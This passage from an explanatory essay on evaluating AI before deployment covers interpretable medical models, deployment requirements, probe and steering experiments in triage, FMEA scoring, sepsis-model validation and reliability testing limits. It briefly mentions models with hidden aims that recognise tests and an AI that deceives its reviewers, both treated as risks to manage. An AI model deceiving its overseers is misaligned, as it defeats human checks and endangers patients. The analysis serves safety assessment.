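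An ordinary test would miss this. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk agrees with the records, including any set aside for testing, because all the asthmatics in them had intensive care. If the hospital then sends 1,000 such patients home, 250 die instead of 50.

The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received prompt treatment, a network might have learned to rate them as low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, but which a person could correct by changing one number.

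In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets with a more accurate kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, and described each patient by 46 features. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their main model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions (GA²M), has the form

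g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In this model, y is whether the patient dies, and E[y] is the probability of death. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The function g converts between probabilities and scores. Because the model adds these parts together, a doctor can view each one as a separate graph. The pneumonia model had 56 such parts. The researchers also tested the method on a much larger dataset, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

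| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM (single features only) | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models were almost as accurate as the less readable ones. The GA²M learned the asthma pattern again, and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps for the same reason. A doctor could see each of these effects and delete it or redraw its graph.

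Opaque models trained on the same patients pick up similar patterns. In *GAM Changer* (2021), a readable model rated patients over 100 as less likely to die than patients twenty years younger. Two opaque models had learned the same pattern, but it was harder to detect in them. So agreement among the models would have been poor evidence that the pattern was safe to act on.

Developers who can see a fault in a model may still not know the right value. When the developers in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) edited a pneumonia model, they set the effect of asthma to zero and called this conservative because asthma might actually raise the risk. Whether the asthma effect is a fault also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the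 care that patients normally receive. It needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. Many after-the-fact explanations approximate the opaque system with something simpler, a weakness Petkovic (2022) also notes in *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"*. The approximation may differ from what the system actually did, and a doctor who reads it has no easy way to tell.

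Rudin also doubted that black boxes are much more accurate than readable models. If a black box predicts better by using a pattern in the data, a sufficiently skilled researcher might be able to build a readable model that uses the same pattern. She allowed that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but wrote, in a passage Ross quotes, "As of yet, I have not encountered such an application."

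Her argument is strongest for data in named columns, such as income, age or blood pressure. It resolves much of the question for a bank's credit model or a pneumonia score, where a deployer can follow Leslie's advice and try a readable model first. Images and free text have no such columns, and Allen and colleagues think interpretable models may be impossible for generative AI. A hospital that wants a tool to process patients' own descriptions of their symptoms may have no readable model that performs about as well.

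A readable model also needs a reader who can recognise a mistake. Doctors saw at once that the asthma rule was strange, but they might easily miss an equally dangerous curve for a blood value they have no firm expectations about.

### Six requirements in place of an open box

In *The Open-Box Fallacy* (May 2026), Konrad, Adam and colleagues accept that knowing how a system works is useful evidence, but argue that it should not be the deciding condition for deployment. Societies license surgeons without knowing how each surgeon's brain reaches a decision, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, liability and the power to withdraw the licence.

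They also argue that permission should be for a particular use, because a model's abilities vary sharply between similar tasks. In one experiment they cite, AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks, but on a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer.

Konrad and colleagues set six requirements for a deployment:

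- Domain coverage: real use falls inside the authorised task.
- Verifier strength: somebody can check the outputs, by formal proof, observation or institutional review.
- Monitoring maturity: the deployer can detect failures and changes in performance after release.
- Accountability clarity: a named person or organisation is responsible.
- Contestability: affected people can get reasons and appeal.
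- Revocation readiness: the deployer has decided in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the system, and who would do so.

Each requirement scores 1 if it is in place and documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a single 0 blocks the deployment.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to rank patients with eye complaints. It uses the tool only for those patients, and it has run a trial comparing the rankings with what eye doctors later found. The head of the department is responsible, and any patient can ask a nurse for a second assessment. The hospital will suspend the tool if it ranks more than 3% of urgent cases too low, but it has no plan for tracking errors after the trial. It therefore scores 0 on tracking and 1 on each of the other five conditions. The average is 0.83, but the lowest score decides, so the hospital may not deploy the tool.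 That result is sensible, because without tracking nobody would know when errors passed 3%. If the hospital adds a monthly review of randomly chosen cases, its lowest score becomes 1 and it may consider deployment, though Konrad and colleagues stress that passing does not oblige anyone to deploy.

They also grade the laws and customs around AI in five fields:

| Field | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
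|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

Monitoring is weak in medicine because few approved devices come with a plan to study them after release. A rejected loan applicant in the United States can get reasons for the decision, but the public can't see whether the lender's model is getting worse. Operators of self-driving cars must report certain crashes, but pedestrians have little means of appeal.

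Konrad and colleagues do not explain how to convert these grades to ones and zeros. If "low" counts as 0, all five fields fail, and the overall score no longer separates medicine from criminal justice. The individual grades are more useful, since a deployer can use them to see what it needs to supply itself. A hospital, for example, can monitor its own tool even if the rules in its field don't require it to.

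The rule has two larger gaps. First, verifier strength measures whether somebody can check the outputs, not how many are right, so a deployer still needs a separate standard for errors. Second, the pneumonia network could have scored 1 on every requirement. Monitoring might eventually have exposed the asthma problem, through the deaths of asthmatic patients. Konrad and colleagues call inspection necessary "where it is the uniquely reliable signal", and mention models with hidden aims, a serious worry now that some models can recognise tests. But none of the six requirements obliges a deployer to find out whether inspection is necessary in its own case.

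### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment on triage to show that understanding a model does not bring control over it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged that 144 contained a hazard and the other 256 were harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%).

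The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take the numbers inside a network as input, on Qwen's internal activity. The probes learned from the physicians' labels to separate hazards from harmless cases, and the best one reached an AUC of 98.2%. The 53 points are the difference between 98.2 and 45.

That subtraction mixes two measures, because AUC also reflects how well a classifier handles harmless cases, and Qwen got 84% of those right. For yes-or-no answers, AUC is the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless cases, which is about 65% for Qwen. The gap in AUC is therefore about 33 points, which is still large.

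The 98.2% may overstate how well the probe detects hazards. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from a set of 200 cases a physician wrote for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from a set of 200 real patient messages. A probe that recognised only which set a case came from would reach an AUC of about 83%. Separate results for the two sets would show how much of the score came from medical content rather than writing style.

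Basu and colleagues next tried to correct the missed hazards by altering internal activity while the models ran. For the concept-based method, they used Steerling-8B, which its developers built around 33,732 labelled medical concepts.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing concepts linked to the hazard | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
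| Suppressing random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Amplifying features linked to hazards | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activity at one layer towards that of detected hazards | Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| The same kind of shift at the next layer, ten times as strong | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best result would raise Qwen's detections from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards (56%). So a model can answer wrongly even when it contains information that would help it answer correctly, and researchers who find that information may not be able to make the model use it. Both models are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and other methods might work better.

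The experiment provides less evidence about whether a deployer should inspect a system before using it. Instead of repairing a fault it discovers, a hospital can reject the tool or avoid using it for the affected patients. It might also run the probe alongside the model as an alarm, if the probe remained accurate on new cases. The results don't count against small readable models like the one for pneumonia, where deleting the asthma term removes its effect. They are more discouraging for efforts to build readable language models, since changing Steerling's relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones.

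### Right answers for wrong reasons

Tests are the only good way to learn how often a system errs, for which patients, and whether it does better than the current staff. A doctor who had studied all 56 graphs of the pneumonia model still wouldn't know its error rate. A sound design also doesn't guarantee that a system will suit a new place. Durán reports that when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' judgment.

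Tests can also expose some cases where a system gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Petkovic describes medical imaging systems that seemed very accurate but relied on the type of X-ray machine, because sick and healthy patients had been scanned on different ones. Researchers found this by inspection. External validation at a hospital that scans everyone on the same machine would probably have revealed it too, because the machine type would no longer have distinguished sick patients from healthy ones.

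The asthma pattern would have passed such a test at any hospital that rushed asthmatics to intensive care. A test exposes a wrong reason only if it includes cases where the wrong reason and the right one lead to different answers. Here, those cases are asthmatics who did not receive intensive care, and doctors could not ethically withhold it for the sake of a test.

A deployer who suspects a particular fault can often test for it without inspecting the system's workings. The pneumonia researchers could have given the neural network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predicted risks. But they first needed a reason to suspect asthma, which they got from the readable rules. Other deployers with tabular data can train a readable model on the same data, list whatever looks strange in it, and test the opaque system for each item. They then need to inspect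 the opaque system mainly to find wrong reasons behind its outputs that nobody has thought of. In large models, inspection will still miss many of these, because researchers can explain only some of the models' behaviour.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the output. If a mathematician asks an opaque model for a proof and a proof assistant (a program that checks every step) accepts it, it doesn't matter how the model found it. An insurer can safely use the asthma pattern as long as its predictions do not change how hospitals treat patients. The danger is greatest when acting on the output removes whatever made it true, as when a hospital sends asthmatics home, and the resulting harm cannot be undone.

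Banks have a milder version of the problem. Rejected applicants never get the chance to repay, so a bank's records cannot show which rejections were mistakes. The bank can find out by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject and accepting some losses. A hospital cannot run the same experiment with asthmatic patients, so it has much more reason to insist on a model it can understand.

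## Finding likely errors and rating how severe they are

A deployer who does not understand how a system works can still list many of the ways it might go wrong, because most of them follow from the job the system does. The standard engineering procedure for this is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product or process could fail, traces the effects of each, and scores the failures to decide which to deal with first. Car makers expect their suppliers to use FMEA, and hospitals use it to check how they deliver radiotherapy.

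Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from individual components and their functions, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Nobody knows what most components of a neural network are for, so asking how one of its layers might fail is of little use. The deployer can instead apply FMEA to the steps of the work around the model.

Quality Digest (2020) describes the car industry handbook's method, in which the team states what each step is supposed to do and then negates it to find the failure modes. If a factory worker has to place a metal part against three reference surfaces before drilling, the failure mode is a part that doesn't touch all three. A triage tool is supposed to give each arriving patient an urgency level in time for the nurse to use it. It can fail by giving a level that is too low or too high, giving none, attaching the right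 level to the wrong patient, or answering after the nurse has decided.

The entries are too broad at first. "Too low" covers both a torn aorta and a sprained ankle, so the team has to split that entry by complaint, age group or time of day until the errors in each resulting entry have roughly the same consequences.

Lists of failures from other systems help to fill the gaps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) has a table of general AI failure modes and the signs that reveal them. A brittle system, for example, changes its answer a lot when somebody rewords the question, and a hospital can test for that by entering the same complaint in two wordings. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a study for the US Navy, includes human failures such as mode confusion, in which an operator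 is mistaken about the system's state.

Some failures cannot be attributed to a single component. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part seems to have worked, but the repair is wrong. A list of likely errors that covered only the model would miss this, so the team also needs entries for the points where one part passes its output to the next.

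### Testing where the system will run

A list of possible failures drawn up without testing doesn't show how often each one happens, and the supplier's figures may not hold at the deployer's own site. The best-known example, now mostly historical, is a model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. The model repeatedly scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, and Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

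*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, about seven in eight of them wrongly, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the 843 cases it caught, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so alerts could have led to earlier treatment for about 7% of the patients with sepsis.

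The two failure modes also make each other worse. One false alarm wastes a few minutes, so a team rating it on its own would call it mild. But after thousands of false alarms, staff learn to ignore alerts, so the true ones do less good.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found a likely reason for the weak performance. They measured an AUC of 0.62 using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance, when they also excluded every score from after a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

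Epic revised the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported in October of that year that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The figures from 2021 describe the older version, so a hospital with the revised one needs a new validation.

### Tasks that look alike

A deployer also has to find out what happens when staff use a tool for a task close to the intended one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (working paper 2023, journal version 2026), the consulting study that Konrad and colleagues cite. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

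About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks that involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. According to the working paper, those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored about 40% higher. The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The right answer depended on details in the notes, although the spreadsheet looked complete. Without AI, 84.5% of these consultants got it right, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

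The researchers picked the brand task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the experiment cannot show how common such tasks are. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might solve the case easily. The consultants do this kind of work for a living but did not notice where the tool stopped being reliable, and that finding probably still holds. Graders scored the written advice of AI users higher than that of consultants without AI, even when its conclusion was wrong. An FMEA for such a tool should therefore include "staff use it for a neighbouring task" as a failure mode and treat the resulting errors as hard to detect.

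Part of the search can run automatically. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a program that writes questions for a language model, collects the wrong answers and groups them into clusters. Models with higher error rates also had more clusters (a correlation of 0.864), so a model that errs more often probably errs in more ways. A hospital could run a program like this before its staff saw the tool, but it would find only the failures that the program's questions trigger.

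### Sorting failures after the fact

Once a system has run for a while, its failed runs are the best source of new entries. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed teams of language models that debate a question over several rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and coding. The teams got 3,543 of them wrong, and the researchers studied the 3,211 of those in which the debate lasted more than one round.

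The researchers had a language model summarise each failed run on a short card and propose three to eight labels for what went wrong, with evidence. They had set six broad categories beforehand and drew the finer ones from the labels. They grouped any labels that fitted no category to see whether a type of error was missing. To check the result, they had three human annotators per run describe the errors in 200 of the runs without seeing the categories. Of the errors the annotators described, 93.4% fitted one of the finer categories.

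Sorting the errors into categories showed which kinds were more common in failed debates. In 94.9% of the failures, the agents did not recover from a mistake or did not keep a correction. Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35%, so counting reasoning mistakes would not have helped a deployer predict which debates would fail. But agents kept a wrong reading of the question in 60% of the failures and only 8% of the successes.

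The analysis also suggested letting the agents look up evidence. On two sets of questions, this cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The models were open ones of up to 120 billion parameters, weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so the percentages will differ elsewhere. Every task was a test item, so wrong answers hurt nobody. The study shows how to sort failures by type, but the deployer still has to rate their severity.

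### Scoring and its main flaw

In traditional FMEA, the team gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be, occurrence (O) how often the failure happens, and detection (D) how hard it is to catch before it does harm. As *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* sets out, the product of the three is the risk priority number:

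RPN = S × O × D

Here are some invented scores for a triage tool:

| Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a torn aorta as non-urgent | Patient may die waiting | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Sends an eye patient to the wrong clinic | Patient loses an hour | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Ranks a sprained ankle as urgent | Others wait longer | 3 | 7 | 6 | 126 |
| Names a clinic that does not exist | Clerk re-enters the case | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

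The torn aorta and the wrong clinic both score 100, although only the aorta error may kill the patient. The sprained ankle scores higher than both. These totals are unreliable because they come from multiplying scores that are only rankings. Multiplying treats a severity of 10 as exactly two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4, when the ranking only means that it is worse.

A cut-off can also exclude a severe failure from closer review. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* gives closer review to failure modes that scored 100 or more, partly to keep their number manageable. Under that rule, a hospital that lowered the torn aorta's detection score from 5 to 4 would reduce its total score to 80 and exclude it from closer review, but would still include the misdirected eye patient.

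The handbook that the American and German car-industry associations published in 2019 replaces the RPN with action priority, a table that converts the three scores into a rating of high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. With the scores above, the torn aorta is rated medium and the wrong clinic low. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard, introduced the same method. Some medical teams still use the RPN. They should at least review every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, as older car-industry practice required, according to Quality Digest.

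Two other rules in the handbook suit opaque systems. The first is that inspection by a person can never earn a detection score better than 6, because people get tired and miss things. If a nurse's glance is the only check on the triage tool, the 5s in the table are too generous. The second is that a failure gets a low priority, even at a severity of 10, if it physically cannot happen. Nobody can establish that a failure is impossible by studying a large neural network, but a hospital can make it impossible from outside, for instance by giving the tool no way to discharge a patient.

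The occurrence score has to come from tests, and the number of tests needed for a given severity has to be calculated separately. For some failures, nobody has a sound basis for the score, and choosing between a 2 and a 3 would be guesswork. *The Role of Risk Modeling* gives the example of an AI system that has learned to deceive its reviewers. The paper rates this failure as catastrophic, with a "low but non-zero" occurrence and almost no chance of detection.

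### What severity consists of

A single severity score combines at least five things: the size of the harm, its reach, its reversibility, who bears it, and how long the error takes to detect. Detection time matters because errors accumulate until somebody notices them.

An error's total reach is the number of people it affects each day multiplied by the number of days it goes undetected. Suppose a bank's model handles 500 applications a day and a fault makes it wrongly reject 2% of them, or 10 people a day. The bank will have wrongly rejected 70 people if it finds the fault after a week, and 900 if it takes 90 days. The bank can therefore make the error less severe by checking sooner, even if it doesn't change the model.

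Who bears the harm affects how the deployer rates it. A wrongful rejection mainly harms the applicant, so a bank that rates severity by its own losses will underrate that error.

Averages also hide severity. Pan and colleagues approximate the risk from an AI agent as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and warn that severity is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are disastrous. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost €10 and one costs €1 million. The true average is about €1,010, but a deployer who observes 100 failures has a 90% chance of seeing only €10 ones and estimating the average at €10. *When and How Severely* (2026) also points out that two kinds of sensor disturbance can push a car off its path by the same average distance but carry different risks, if the failures from one of them fall mostly in the severe classes.

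Raters can also score the same failure differently. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* compared the scores that language models and a team of experts gave to 79 failure modes. The models' average severity score was 7.3 and the experts' was 4.1. The models also rated the failures as harder to detect (5.4 against 2.8), though the occurrence scores were similar. The mean risk priority number (RPN) was 110 for the models and 36 for the experts. With a cut-off of 100, the choice of rater could decide whether a typical failure got any attention.

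No measurement can settle which of them was right. Such gaps probably arise partly because some raters picture the usual outcome and others the worst plausible one. For example, a patient with chest pain whom a tool ranks too low usually has nothing dangerous, but occasionally has a torn aorta. Raters may also weigh the five components differently or judge the harm from different roles. A hospital manager and a patient may disagree about how bad a four-hour wait is. A team can reduce the first problem by agreeing to score the worst credible outcome and recording the usual one separately. It can't remove the other differences, but it can include people who would bear the harm and record any disagreements. In the radiotherapy analysis, two physicists scored each failure independently, and the team then discussed the scores until it agreed. A formal record of where the physicists had differed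 would have shown which scores were least certain, but the team didn't keep one.

Another approach is to define a few classes by what the deployer will do about them. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted four from an American military safety standard:

| Class | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole process can no longer be relied on | Stop automated processing |
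| Critical | Results are materially wrong, or important findings are missing | A person reviews before anyone relies on them |
| Marginal | Results are worse but usable | Periodic sampling |
| Negligible | Little effect on operations | Automatic handling |

The researchers tested the classes on an AI system for auditing accounts, with 220 runs on synthetic documents in which they had planted errors. Fixed rules put 10,210 findings in the marginal class and 243 in the critical one, so people had to look at only about 2% of them. But the runs with planted errors looked no different from the clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked any difference. The sorting saved a lot of work on the problems the monitors had found, but it didn't help with the planted errors. Most of the researchers work for a company in this business, so they deserve credit for reporting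 the result so plainly.

### Known and unknown hazards

This scoring applies only to failures already on the list. ISO 21448, a car industry standard (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), deals with the others. It covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. The sensor and software work as built but are not good enough for that situation.

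The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether anybody knows about them:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles an ordinary junction | The brake is known to misread a certain sign |
| **Unknown** | An untested junction that the car would handle | A sign nobody has tried, which the car would misread |

The manufacturer assesses the risk of known hazardous scenarios and changes the system until that risk is acceptable, but it has to search for the unknown ones. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes one search method from the standard, which is to vary a scenario's details, systematically or at random, and see what goes wrong. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists others, including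 exploration on real roads and long-term testing with a fleet of cars.

When testers find a hazardous scenario, such as a sign that a car misreads, the scenario moves from unknown to known. The risk does not fall until the manufacturer improves the system or stops it from operating where such signs stand. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the number of scenarios in each group is a poor guide to danger, because risk depends on how often a scenario occurs and how much harm it does. A manufacturer could remove a hundred rare, mild hazards but leave a deadly one in place.

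The unknown hazardous group never becomes empty, and it can grow again when traffic rules or road conditions change. The standard therefore requires statistical evidence before release that the remaining risk is low enough, and monitoring afterwards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard still assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. That is doubtful for a car on open roads and more so for a chatbot, whose users can type anything. Still, the four groups are useful outside driving. For example, a hospital that has tested its triage tool only on adults can classify the tool's errors with children as mostly unknown.

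### Estimating what is still unseen

A deployer can estimate how much the list is missing from the failures that have turned up only once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If n is the number of failures observed so far and f₁ the number of types seen exactly once, then

share of future failures that will be of unseen types ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a hospital has recorded 40 failures of its triage tool and sorted them by type, and 6 of the types have occurred only once. Then an estimated 6/40, or 15%, of future failures will be of types not yet on the list.

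If we remove one of the 40 failures at random, the chance that its type does not appear among the other 39 is 6 in 40, because six types occurred only once. The next failure should have about the same chance of being a new type.

The 15% is a share of failures, not patients. If the hospital sees 50,000 patients a year and the tool fails with 2% of them, there will be 1,000 failures a year, and about 150 of them will be of kinds nobody at the hospital has recorded.

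Software testers use the same estimate. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which one program feeds huge numbers of random inputs to another to try to make it crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-reading program, 447 paths through the program had each been taken by exactly one input, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. Because no input had yet caused a crash, this was also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next one would. After 24 hours, this limit had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

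The estimate depends on several assumptions, and a hospital will find them harder to meet than a fuzzer does:

- The failures are independent. If one software update causes ten of the 40, the hospital has less evidence than it seems.
- Future use resembles past use. Failures from a summer tell little about a flu season. For the same reason, the figures in *STADS* apply only to inputs that the fuzzer is able to generate.
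- Staff notice and record failures of every type about equally well. A type that nobody can detect never enters the count, even as a singleton.
- The team sorts failures consistently and at a sensible level of detail.

The last assumption is easy to break without noticing. The estimate is zero if the hospital files every failure under "wrong urgency level", because no type then occurs only once, and 100% if it treats every failure as unique. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show a similar effect when they measure how well data covers the situations a system will encounter. They first sorted motion-sensor recordings into 14 categories, one for each activity, and then split these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement into 78. The share of situations with too few examples rose sharply, although the data had not changed.

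A deployer should count the error categories that have only one entry before anyone merges them, because merging removes the cases that a Good–Turing estimate needs. Pitre and colleagues told the language model that consolidated their categories not to keep tiny one-off labels. This made the list clearer, but it left only one category with a single entry among roughly 15,000 entries, so a Good–Turing estimate from the final list would be close to zero because of the merging. Rare types can also take many runs to appear. In their sampling, 50 runs found 80.8% of the fine categories, but finding 99.2% took 2,000 runs.

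Forty failures are also too few for a precise estimate. If four more of the hospital's failure types had occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a 95% range for the unseen share of zero to about a third. And the estimate doesn't measure severity. The unseen 15% could all be misspelt clinic names, or could include the torn aorta. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each situation by the harm an error there would do. A hospital can do this for conditions whose dangers its doctors already know.

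## How much testing each level of severity demands

A system is worth using when its benefit outweighs the harm from its errors. Let b be the benefit per case, p the chance that a case ends in a particular harmful error, and c the cost of that harm. On average, the deployer gains if

b > p × c

The highest error rate the deployer can accept is therefore the break-even rate, b/c. If an error does a hundred times as much harm, that rate is a hundred times lower.

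The system's error rate should be compared with that of existing practice. If staff already make the same error at a rate q, the system adds only p − q to the error rate, and the condition becomes p < q + b/c. Suppose nurses miss 10 emergencies in every 100,000 patients, a hospital puts the cost of each at €2 million, and a tool would save €20 a patient. The tool would break even if it missed 11 emergencies per 100,000 patients.

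### Counting clean cases

The deployer seldom knows p and has to estimate it from tests. If a system errs at rate p and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers want this chance to be no more than 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n cases without an error, the deployer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p. This means that a system with an error rate of p or more would produce no errors in n cases at most one time in twenty.

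| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Total cases needed if one error turns up | Time to see the clean cases, at 50,000 patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | about 4.7 million | 60 years |

A record is "clean" if it shows no cases of the harm in question, even if it shows other mistakes. A triage tool that sends someone to the wrong clinic every day can still have a clean record on missed emergencies.

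Suppose a tool saves a hospital €20 per patient but might miss emergencies that a nurse would have caught, each costing €2 million. Its break-even rate is 20/2,000,000, or 1 in 100,000, so the hospital needs about 300,000 cases without such a miss, or six years of patients. If a limit on use, such as forbidding the tool to send anyone home, cuts the harm from an error to €20,000, the break-even rate rises to 1 in 1,000. The hospital then needs only about 3,000 such cases, which it sees in three weeks. Combining the two formulas gives n ≈ 3c/b, where n is the number of cases needed, c is the harm per error and b is the saving per patient, so the testing required grows in proportion to severity.

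The 95% confidence level is also a choice. The first version of the tool would need about 460,000 clean cases at 99% confidence and about 69,000 at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes accepts for components.

Knowing a failure mode can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose the hospital fears only one error, missing a torn aorta, which one patient in 10,000 has. To keep the overall error rate below 1 in 100,000, the tool must miss fewer than one torn aorta in ten. By the formula, showing this requires 29 torn aortas with no misses. The hospital can collect these from the archives of several hospitals instead of testing 300,000 ordinary patients, who would include only about 30 torn aortas. It still needs ordinary patients to test for failure modes that aren't on its list.

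### Why tests cannot show extreme reliability

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

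Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last fault to appear.

Systems that make decisions infrequently take less time to test. Flight software handles perhaps ten inputs a second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail on each flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the software received one input a day, and a test still took a tenth of a second, the required testing would shrink from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Triage tools and credit models are much closer to this case, since a tester can run years of old records through them quickly. But someone also has to establish the right answer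 for each record, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than running the system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

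t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. An observer can be 95% sure of only about 53 more hours without a failure.

Extreme reliability targets can make sense. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They argue that nobody can confirm such a target by testing before the aircraft fly. Britain's nuclear industry dealt with this problem by assuming in its safety calculations that critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it looks, so plants need separate protection as well.

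### The driving record

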